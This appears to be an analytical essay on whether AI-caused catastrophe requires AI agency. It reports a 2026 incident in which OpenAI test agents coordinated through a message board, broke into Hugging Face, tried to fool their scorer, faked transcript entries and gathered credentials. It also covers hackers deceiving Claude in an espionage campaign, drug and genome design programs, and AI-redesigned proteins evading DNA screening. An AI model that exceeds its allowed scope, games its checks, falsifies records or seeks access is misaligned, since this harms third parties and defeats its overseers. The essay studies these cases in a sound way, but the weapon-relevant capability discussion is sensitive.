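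The evaluation's developers estimated that roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks could not be solved as set, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another such group.

Agents that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the message board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and had not intended to release. The rest ran on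 GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied a small part of a private dataset into a public dataset. The agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products.

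### What moved the agents

METR used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The model classified 97 agents as looking for information about, or access to, the program that scored the test, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as showing a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as trying to help the other agents. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. It warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

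The agents were interested in the scoring program because they were mistaken about what it checked. Most of them had already got the correct flag by cheating. But they had read about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they looked for a way to fool it. The version that OpenAI was running did not check this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that breaking into another company did not improve the agents' scores.

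This fits the invented case of the impossible task quite closely. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One wrote that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

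There is also some evidence of power-seeking. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group. This is instrumental convergence in a real system, although the agents were pursuing a test score. Some agents also gave up their own chance of success by running experiments likely to end their runs, so that others could learn from the results. The simple version of the theory would not predict this, because an agent concerned only with its own task would have no reason to do it. The most likely explanation is that the agents' goals had shifted, since OpenAI also found that they adopted goals from one another.

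The agents showed some restraint, but inconsistently. Some read the message board, called the activity unethical and left. Another vetoed a proposal to send a polite email to a dataset's owner because it would be manipulating a person, although METR thinks the same agent likely took part in the break-in. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

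METR also found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small tests of a way to deceive the automated scorer, and METR saw little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people. But the faked entries could still mislead people, who rely on the same transcripts to find out what an agent did.

Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account of the break-in, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In Carlsmith's argument, an agent can do harm without intending to, because it pursues another goal and treats other people's property as a means to it.

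### Missed warnings and a late discovery

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board.

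Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems prompted a wider investigation. By 20 July OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

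OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, restricted access to the research model and, by 25 July, ended all training and use of it. It also paused some training of models intended for release. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning during tests and training that involve tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken.

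OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That comparison is generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight from the incident. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. This suggests that the agents' behaviour depended heavily on the set-up, which supports the view that developers can do a lot about it, although a single agent was enough to start the message board.

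These findings come mostly from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent six days on its premises and had access to a great deal of material, but their agreement excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, its response and how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents in which agents at the major AI companies misbehaved.

### The five questions

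OpenAI set the original aim, which was to pass a test, but the agents themselves planned and carried out the attack on Hugging Face. No person chose the target or approved a step, and when one agent hesitated, another agent gave it the go-ahead. The agents supplied the skill, the labour and the decision to attack. "Uplift" is an awkward word for what the AI added, because there was no human attacker to help.

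OpenAI's staff could have stopped the attack and had the authority to do so from the start. There is no sign that the agents fought the final shutdown. The closest they came to resistance was rebuilding a message board that OpenAI had removed, but the company's leaders had not yet understood what the board was for. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, but OpenAI trained the model to persist, ran it with reduced safeguards and let the tests continue after a warning. Like the benefits office case, this one falls between misuse and accident.

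The attack harmed a company and exposed some private data. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports any grave injury to people, so the incident falls short of serious harm and can't be used to test any of the three claims about agency. It does strengthen one part of Carlsmith's argument by showing that agents can make and carry out harmful plans that nobody intended, although the damage was far less than a trillion dollars.

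Agency made the difference in this case. If the same model had only been able to report that Hugging Face's servers might hold useful files, an OpenAI employee would have had to break in, and it is hard to imagine one doing that for a test score.

### One route to catastrophe

If every step of Carlsmith's argument is correct, AI agents could cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. That route requires an agent, because only an agent can seek anything. But it doesn't follow that every route to catastrophe requires one.

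Carlsmith doesn't claim that it follows. He describes his subject as one very specific worry among many, which include other ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. His strongest comparative statement is that power-seeking seems to him the most salient route to existential catastrophe "from unintended AI behavior", which excludes everything that people do with AI on purpose.

It also limits his reason for worrying less about systems that don't seek power. He finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the harm such systems cause. That is persuasive if the people in charge want the harm to stop. But people who intend the harm can do the planning themselves, and will defend the system against anyone who tries to switch it off.

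## Human planners with capable machines: the espionage campaign of 2025

An AI system that cannot form plans might still contribute to a catastrophe if a person does the planning. A variation on Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment shows how this could happen. In the original, someone gives a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system plans ahead, recognizes that people are both an obstacle and a source of raw material, and turns them into paperclips along with everything else.

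In the variation, the system is just as good at engineering, hacking or persuasion but has no strategy. It doesn't understand what it could gain from power over people, and if left alone it would finish its current task and stop. Its owner wants power, however, and does the planning herself. She breaks her scheme into tasks the system can do, decides when to strike, hides the operation from anyone who might object, and runs more copies of the system as the operation grows. By the end, everyone else is dead or has permanently lost any say over the future.

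The victims are no better off than in Bostrom's version. According to the human-planner argument, the outcome depends on whether the person and the machine together have the capability and planning required. The AI needs only the first of Carlsmith's three properties, advanced capability.

In a more realistic version, an intelligence agency replaces the owner. Its system breaks into foreign governments' computers and spreads false stories better than any human team could, but officers choose the targets and decide how to respond when somebody notices. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, is a precedent without AI. People spent years gathering intelligence and planning the attack, and the worm did what they had programmed it to do.

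Another part of the argument is that highly capable systems may arrive well before systems that plan for themselves, so people could misuse AI catastrophically before AI could seek power. Such a gap looks less likely now that companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. But even if both dangers arrive together, people can still do the planning.

### About thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

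In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The hackers targeted about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that they got into a handful.

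Humans chose the targets, built the software that passed tasks to Claude and tracked the results, and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own.

The hackers kept three important decisions for themselves:

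- whether to move from examining a target to attacking it
- whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network
- which data to take and keep

In a shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is still faster than people can work.

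Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as secret. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### How much did the AI do?

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a more modest account in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said people did the hardest part, which was building the software around Claude. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude, but called it "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The hackers mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off.

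The figure of 80 to 90% measures tactical work during the attacks, and would presumably be lower if it included building the software. It also gives little idea of who made the important decisions. A builder does most of the work on a house, but the client can still decide where it goes and whether to build it.

Outside researchers had doubts about more than the percentage. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical evidence that would let other organisations check whether the same hackers had attacked them. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared such evidence privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up or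 how often people had to intervene.

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, who thought the campaign looked more like advanced automation than true autonomy. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but was worried that the AI largely coordinated them.

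These doubts seem justified, because the published account comes from a company that sells the model and has an interest in showing that it catches misuse. But even on the sceptics' account, Claude took long sequences of actions on other people's computers and chose many of the steps itself. By the definition used here it was an AI agent, although a closely supervised one. Anthropic lists agency as one of three features of AI models that the attack relied on, along with intelligence and access to software tools.

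*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic study, also emphasised agency. It covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of groups with medium scores. Guru and her colleagues attribute the difference to how the hackers got an AI agent to link the stages of an attack. The comparison is partly circular, because the score includes how much the model contributed to the harm.

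The campaign therefore supports the human-planner argument only in part. It shows that people can supply the aim, the overall strategy and the concealment, and leave most of the labour to a machine. It doesn't show that a machine with no agency would have done as well, because Claude planned many of the individual steps. Planning and execution may be hard to separate in hacking, where carrying out a difficult task involves a good deal of planning.

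It is less clear that the AI's agency made the difference between success and failure. If Klein's estimate is right, Claude saved the hackers the work of about ten people. That would matter a great deal to a lone criminal, but a state can hire ten people, and might have broken into the same organisations using Claude only as an adviser, or not at all.

The hackers could have stopped at any of their own decision points. Anthropic stopped their use of Claude by banning accounts as it found them during a ten-day investigation. The reported harm was the theft of data from a few organisations, with no grave injury to anyone, so it falls short of serious harm. GTG-1002 is therefore not a counterexample to any of the three claims about agency, because the harm was too small and the system was not a tool.

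### Objections to the human-planner argument

The owner and her paperclip system together have a goal, make plans and act on them, so agency was necessary, but only in the trivial sense that the opening section set aside. It still matters in practice whether the planner is a person, because the state can threaten a person with punishment, her employees can report her, and she has to send the machine instructions that somebody might notice.

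Anthropic could notice such instructions because the hackers were using its service. A government that ran its own model would leave no record with an outside company. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected a state to run its own model, and suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen. The law is also a weak deterrent if the planner works for the state. So a human planner creates more opportunities to prevent the harm, but the most powerful planners can remove many of those opportunities.

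Another objection is that this is only the old problem of dual-use technology, which people can use for good or harm. Nuclear weapons and engineered germs have no agency either, and nobody needed a theory of AI to worry about them. Defenders of the argument reply that AI differs in three ways: one system can help with many kinds of harm, people can copy software almost for free, and AI keeps improving.

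Some evidence supports the first and third of these. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to use the company's models for purposes including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, and biological and conventional weapons. Guru and her colleagues found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study, though better detection may explain part of the increase. Whether attackers can easily copy a model depends on who holds it. Anthropic could cut off GTG-1002 with a ban because the hackers never had a copy of Claude, but a ban can't stop someone from using a model they have downloaded.

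Even if AI were just another dual-use technology, that would not show that catastrophe requires an AI agent, because a familiar kind of danger can still be catastrophic. The objection works better against the claim that AI is dangerous in an entirely new way.

Some research on safe agents should help with this problem, since a model that reliably refuses harmful work is harder to misuse, but it may not solve it. Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harm, and the hackers got around this by deceiving it. Even a system that is perfectly loyal to its owner would be dangerous if the owner planned to do serious harm.

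The objection about scale is more serious. One person can direct only so many machines, while AI agents that direct themselves have no such limit. GTG-1002 suggests that the limit may be fairly high. In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the AI worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Even at the lowest ratio of AI time to human time in these examples, one person could in principle supervise six operations at once.

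By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of hacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One activist, working alone against European political organisations, took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. A Chinese-speaking group, whose members included two undergraduates, had agents that kept searching for software flaws while their owners were away. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed what to steal. Anthropic says it selected unusually notable cases, and Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects.

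However, this reply weakens the original argument. One person can oversee more work in these cases because the AI makes more decisions between human checks. The more a planner relies on this, the more her machine is an agent. A tool can work on a very large scale without agency if the task is always the same, such as scoring a million files with one formula. For work that changes from hour to hour, a planner without agents still needs many employees. A government already has them, so the objection is much weaker against states than against individuals.

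Finally, one person's victory might not be an existential catastrophe, since at least one person would still be in charge of the future. The reply is that everyone else would have lost control of their lives permanently and by force, and that a ruler with no further use for other people might kill them. The second point seems right, but the first depends on the loss being permanent, which the paperclip variation assumes without explaining. Unlike Bostrom's system, the owner will grow old and die, and her successors may then quarrel or give power back. The story therefore shows only that an existential catastrophe with a human planner is conceivable.

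### Alex Flint's argument from human power

The human-planner argument assumes a person who intends harm. Alex Flint's *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) makes a case for concern about AI that requires neither such a person nor the concept of agency. It starts from the fact that every powerful system people have built so far, including courts, governments and financial markets, uses humans as parts. If everyone who worked in the justice system disappeared, nobody would serve a summons. Google's search engine can answer a query without human help, but it would soon stop working without the people who maintain its software, data centres and power supply.

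Some machines already run for a while without people, but they have little power of their own. The Curiosity rover on Mars can do a few things by itself, for example, but it affects the future only because people on Earth use its data. Flint's argument is about what happens when machines have both features:

1. AI may soon produce systems that have great influence over the future and don't need humans as parts.
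2. People will probably use such systems for their own purposes, as they have usually done with other sources of power.
3. People are good at gradually improving things they can tinker with, such as aeroplanes and telephones. They have not been able to tinker with human minds in this way, which has limited how far they could improve any system made of people. A system without human parts has no such limit.
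4. Human power will therefore grow quickly, over years or decades. People might later lose this power to AI, or they might keep it for good.
5. Human power has grown enormously over the past few thousand years, and existential risk has grown with it. By default, another rapid increase in power should be expected to raise the risk again.

Flint compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly gains vast wealth and the ability to remake the world. The change could go well if it came slowly enough for the teenager to become wiser. But Flint sees no sign that anyone has chosen a wise pace for AI, because companies seem to introduce it as fast as ordinary economic incentives lead them to.

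The argument applies equally to AI agents, simulated human minds, and factories and government offices that people gradually automate. Flint still considers agency central to solving the problem of controlling AI, but not to explaining why the problem exists.

Some of Flint's systems would be agents in the sense used here, even though Flint avoids the word "agency". A court without human judges or officials, for example, would have to assess evidence, reach decisions and enforce them, which comes close to agency. Flint's argument works best against the narrower idea that AI is dangerous only if it turns against the people who use it.

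The historical step is also less secure than it looks. Much of the increase in existential risk came from a few recent inventions, above all nuclear weapons, rather than steadily with every gain in human power. Vaccines and better farming made people more powerful too. Flint accepts that power can grow without adding to the risk, and claims only that the two tend to rise together over the long term. That trend is a good reason to pay attention to AI, but it doesn't describe how a particular system would lead to an existential catastrophe. A counterexample to the claim that only an AI agent could cause one would need to describe that sequence of events.

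## Programs that design molecules and genomes

Flint's argument gives a reason to worry about AI but does not describe a sequence of events that ends in catastrophe. The most concrete candidates for such a sequence come from chemistry and biology. A program that designs molecules or genomes returns a list of suggestions and cannot act on them. People have to decide which ones to make and how to use them. If such a list could still help cause a catastrophe, then catastrophe does not require an AI agent.

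### A drug-discovery program in reverse

The organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to talk about how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. Its scientists later wrote that in decades of working on medicines, they had never thought about the question. To prepare the talk, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues modified one of the company's programs, which invents molecules and scores them. The program normally adds points for a useful effect in the body and subtracts points for predicted toxicity. They changed it to reward toxicity instead.

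In under six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), these molecules included a nerve agent so potent that a few grains can kill a person, and new molecules that appeared even more toxic. The program also rediscovered many other known chemical weapons, although its training data did not include these nerve agents.

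Nobody made any of the molecules, and the team did not check whether a chemist could. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, rightly concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a program and how many candidates it then finds, but not that any particular new molecule is poisonous. The program did rediscover known weapons, however, which suggests that its predictions were more than noise.

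The team withheld the operational details. Ekins recalls in later slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that the editor and reviewers then removed more. He recommends limiting access to such programs and keeping a human in the loop, and asks whether the team should have published at all.

This program fits Karnofsky's idea of a tool very closely, since it calculates and reports. It does have a preference in the sense used by Bengio and colleagues, because it ranks one molecule above another. But people chose that preference, reversed it and could have reversed it back. A rule against AI that acts in the world would not have affected the experiment.

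Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, considered it unreasonable to fear that such a list would help a murderer, because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. The history of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, supports his view. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and it made a nerve agent that was already well known. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who retells the story in *ASI existential risk* (2025), cites a historian's estimate that police found enough of the agent to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Although its design was good, the cult struggled to deliver the poison to its victims.

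A new poison might still cause trouble for inspectors who work from lists of known poisons. But a poison has to reach each victim, so killing millions takes a large amount and a way to spread it. A virus reproduces, which is why most arguments about catastrophe concern biology.

### Sixteen working viruses

A genome language model learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and can then write new DNA. In September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in California reported that two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, had written the complete genomes of working viruses. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* quotes the project's leader, Brian Hie, as saying that no AI had done this before. The viruses were bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria, not people.

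*Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, was published in *Science* in August 2026 and used a well-studied natural phage as the template. The models generated thousands of candidates, and the researchers selected nearly 300 of them, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). They built 285, and 16 produced viruses that could reproduce and kill bacteria, a success rate of about 6%. Some outperformed the natural phage in direct competition. A mixture of the new phages also killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one. Such mixtures could eventually help patients whose infections no longer respond to antibiotics.

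How much the AI contributed to this is less clear. People chose the template, filtered the candidates, built them and tested them. A PREreview assessment of the 2025 manuscript praised the laboratory work but criticized the study for lacking explicit baselines. It is hard to tell what the model added without knowing how many designs from a simpler method would have worked.

Designing these phages is also a long way from designing a human pathogen. A 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, found no published study that had used AI to design a new human pathogen and then shown in the laboratory that it worked. The review also notes that the viable phage genomes from Evo 2 stay fairly close to known ones. Even a 6% success rate is an achievement, though, because a laboratory that can build 285 candidates needs only one that works.

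### Danger by way of other technologies

These experiments are examples of a more general argument. In AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a page from a research project on the future of AI, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Some technologies other than AI would threaten humanity if somebody developed them.
2. AI will make their development much faster.
3. AI will put them within reach of many more people.
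4. So AI poses an existential risk.

The argument does not require the AI to want anything. But the page describes several versions of it, and some depend on agents more than others.

One version of the argument is only about speed. If AI brings dangerous inventions forward, humanity will have less time to prepare for them. But AI should also speed up vaccines, disease detection and other protection. Which effect is larger will vary by technology and can't be determined from this argument.

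Another version of the argument is that AI could replace people unwilling to help with an unpopular project, such as a massacre. This is a good argument, but it is much stronger for agents than for tools. A program that only returns designs replaces only the designers, so the plotters still have to find people for everything else.

Harm could also come from an accident. As powerful technologies spread, somebody is more likely to make a terrible mistake with one. A design tool could add to this risk by helping well-meaning researchers make something they don't fully understand. This would not be misuse, because no one would intend harm.

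Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, give two objections to the general argument: that developing a terrible technology does not make its use highly likely, and that technologies terrible enough to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. The first objection is more reassuring about a weapon that only a few governments can build than about one that thousands of people can build.

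### Is the world vulnerable?

Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" concerns that last possibility. As Nielsen explains it, the question is whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill most of it. Nobody knows of one. But humanity has so far had no way to check in advance that its next invention won't be one, and it cannot easily forget a discovery afterwards. (Bostrom considers extremely thorough surveillance as a remedy, which would bring dangers of its own.)

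Nielsen's candidates include an engineered virus, nuclear weapons that are easy to make, and mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them. Nobody has made one, but the review by Chan and colleagues reports an estimate that doing so may become possible within decades. In December 2024 scientists called for a halt to research on mirror life, and Nielsen reports that many who had worked on it publicly gave it up. This is encouraging evidence that experts can recognise a possible recipe for ruin and decide not to pursue it. But such restraint depends on the experts being few and responsible, and AI could greatly increase the number of people with the necessary expertise.

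Nielsen argues that deep understanding of the world is dual-use. The physics of the early twentieth century made modern electronics and much of modern medicine possible, and it also led to nuclear weapons. He sees no way people could have had those benefits without the weapons. On this view, an AI that understood biology well enough to cure most diseases would also understand how to cause them.

Nielsen accepts that training an AI to withhold dangerous knowledge works for some products, but thinks this approach is unstable. "Understand reality" is a clear target for engineers, while people disagree about which truths an AI should withhold. Armies, open-source groups and people who value truth above everything else will choose different restrictions. And once a company knows how to build a powerful system with restrictions, somebody else can use the same methods to build one without them.

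If Nielsen is right, AI could lead to catastrophe even if every system obeyed its owner or had no goals. A perfectly honest system like Scientist AI would be dangerous because people could use its correct answers to do harm. Nielsen also suspects that much work on alignment (making AI do what people intend) increases the danger, since it makes AI easier to sell, which speeds up its development.

The Evo models provide a small test of his claim. Their developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* notes that Evo 2 performed poorly on proteins from viruses that infect people. The model could still design phages, so useful and dangerous knowledge can be separated, at least for a while. But Chan and colleagues report that other researchers recovered some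 of the missing ability by training the model further. Learning the useful knowledge apparently does not give a model the dangerous knowledge, but it reduces how much more the model has to learn to acquire it.

Nielsen's argument is about superintelligence, which he assumes can act in the physical world as well as think. He says he is not contrasting misuse with agents that escape control, because the power itself worries him, whoever holds it. When applied only to tools, his argument can't rely on the machine's ability to act, so it depends heavily on what people can do with the machine's answers.

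### From a design to a weapon

Chan and colleagues list the stages at which AI might help someone cause a biological disaster: gathering information, designing an organism, obtaining materials, making the organism, testing it, producing more of it and possibly releasing it. A design program helps with the second stage. At each later stage, the attempt can fail or someone else can notice it.

A tool can't add much to an attacker's chance of success at a stage that was already easy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of finding a workable design in published research and a 2% chance of completing all the other stages. The overall chance of success is 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8%. A perfect design program would raise it only to 2%, while an assistant that didn't help with the design but doubled the chance of completing the other stages would raise it to 3.6%.

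The calculation changes if the attacker wants something worse than nature provides. There may be no suitable published design, so the attacker would have almost no chance of finding one and would depend on a program to supply it. However, Chan and colleagues warn that a novel sequence is not necessarily harmful. A pathogen that could cause a large disaster would need several properties at once, and the program would have to get all of them right.

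Chatbots might help more people make dangerous things that already exist, while design programs might help a few skilled people make new ones. Most of the experimental evidence is about chatbots.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest test of whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous questions removed. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models.

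Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was a harmless stand-in. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and had to work out which of the available materials to use. The researchers who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

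The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favorable to the chatbots. In growing human cells, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62.

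The models often gave wrong answers when the work required choosing and assembling pieces of DNA, and beginners could not tell that the answers were wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. This makes sense for manual skills, which are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading a description.

The trial does not rule out that chatbots help. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people succeeded that the trial had little statistical power. If AI had doubled a beginner's odds of completing the central tasks, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The models also date from mid-2025, and people may have become better at using them since.

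Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt would be. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not require anyone to combine them into a complete process. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst the most advanced AI could do. But the trial suggests that in 2025 an untrained person with a chatbot was still far from being able to make a virus.

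### Digital skill and physical skill

AI has made a clearer difference on computer-based tasks and written tests than it did in laboratory work in Massachusetts. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, the best model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialities.

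According to an analysis cited in the same review and written after the novice trial, the barrier posed by manual skill is overstated, and current models can accurately guide a user through making a known human virus. Accurate guidance is necessary but may not be enough. The beginners in Massachusetts often had accurate instructions for growing cells, yet nearly a third of the AI group failed that task.

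AI could also get around the barrier by directing machines that do the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe an evaluation in which a language model wrote scripts that successfully directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. Other AI systems have planned and carried out chemical reactions on automated equipment. If this continues, an attacker may need less manual skill.

But these systems are becoming agents. An AI that plans an experiment, runs it on a robot, detects a failure and tries again is choosing and carrying out actions toward a goal. The most likely way for AI to help an unskilled attacker therefore involves some agency, even if the attacker sets the goal. Skilled people with their own laboratory need AI agency less, and might gain a good deal from a program that only designs molecules or genomes.

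Chan and colleagues draw a similar distinction between kinds of attacker. Someone acting alone gains mainly information and advice from AI, and still struggles with the physical work. An organised group can pool its members' skills and turn the same information into results. A government programme already has specialists and advanced equipment, so AI adds relatively little, but even a small improvement to such a capable programme could matter.

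### Stopping the order instead of the answer

If attackers fail at the physical stages, it seems natural to put the defences there. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a general case for this in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). Their example is emails that trick people into revealing their passwords. A marketer and a thief can both ask a model for a persuasive email, and nothing in the request identifies which of them is asking. They conclude that the main defences belong downstream of the model, for example in the filters that check incoming email.

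Their point applies even more strongly to programs that design molecules and genomes. A chatbot can refuse a request that sounds malicious, but a genome model is given a stretch of DNA to continue, and nothing in that request reveals what the user intends. Chan and colleagues conclude that most of the protection has to come from controls outside the model.

The most promising place for such a control is DNA synthesis, where companies make physical molecules from digital sequences. Many companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. AI threatens this check because it can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different but the protein may still work.

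In *The Paraphrase Project*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) worked with four DNA-synthesis companies to test how serious the problem was. They used AI to redesign hazardous proteins, producing more than 75,000 versions according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and found that the screening software could not catch them reliably. The team then helped write and distribute an update. In a second trial, the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec, which also reports that nobody knows how the redesigned proteins would behave in reality.

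This case supports downstream defence. Researchers found the weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it, and a software update fixed most of it without changing any AI model. The update also works against designs from models that anyone can download, which their developers can no longer monitor or restrict. One survey that Chan and colleagues cite examined 57 leading biological AI tools and found that 61.5% of those it considered potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

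The remaining weaknesses are mostly institutional. Screening standards vary between companies. In a commentary on the phage study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for a legal duty to screen, because the safeguards are voluntary. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA, so no outside company sees the order. Chan and colleagues want manufacturers to build screening into these machines, and they want software that recognises what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. DNA screening does not cover poisons, and when Urbina and Ekins published their experiment they described chemical synthesis as poorly regulated, with few or no checks.

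Nielsen says the best reply to his argument is to rely on such institutions. He agrees that this has worked for thousands of inventions and will probably work for AI in the short term. But he argues that institutions need time, because they learn from small problems before they face large ones. A sudden advance may skip the small problems, and even experts can fail to foresee it. Admiral William Leahy, who considered himself an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen adds that nothing guarantees a defence against every weapon.

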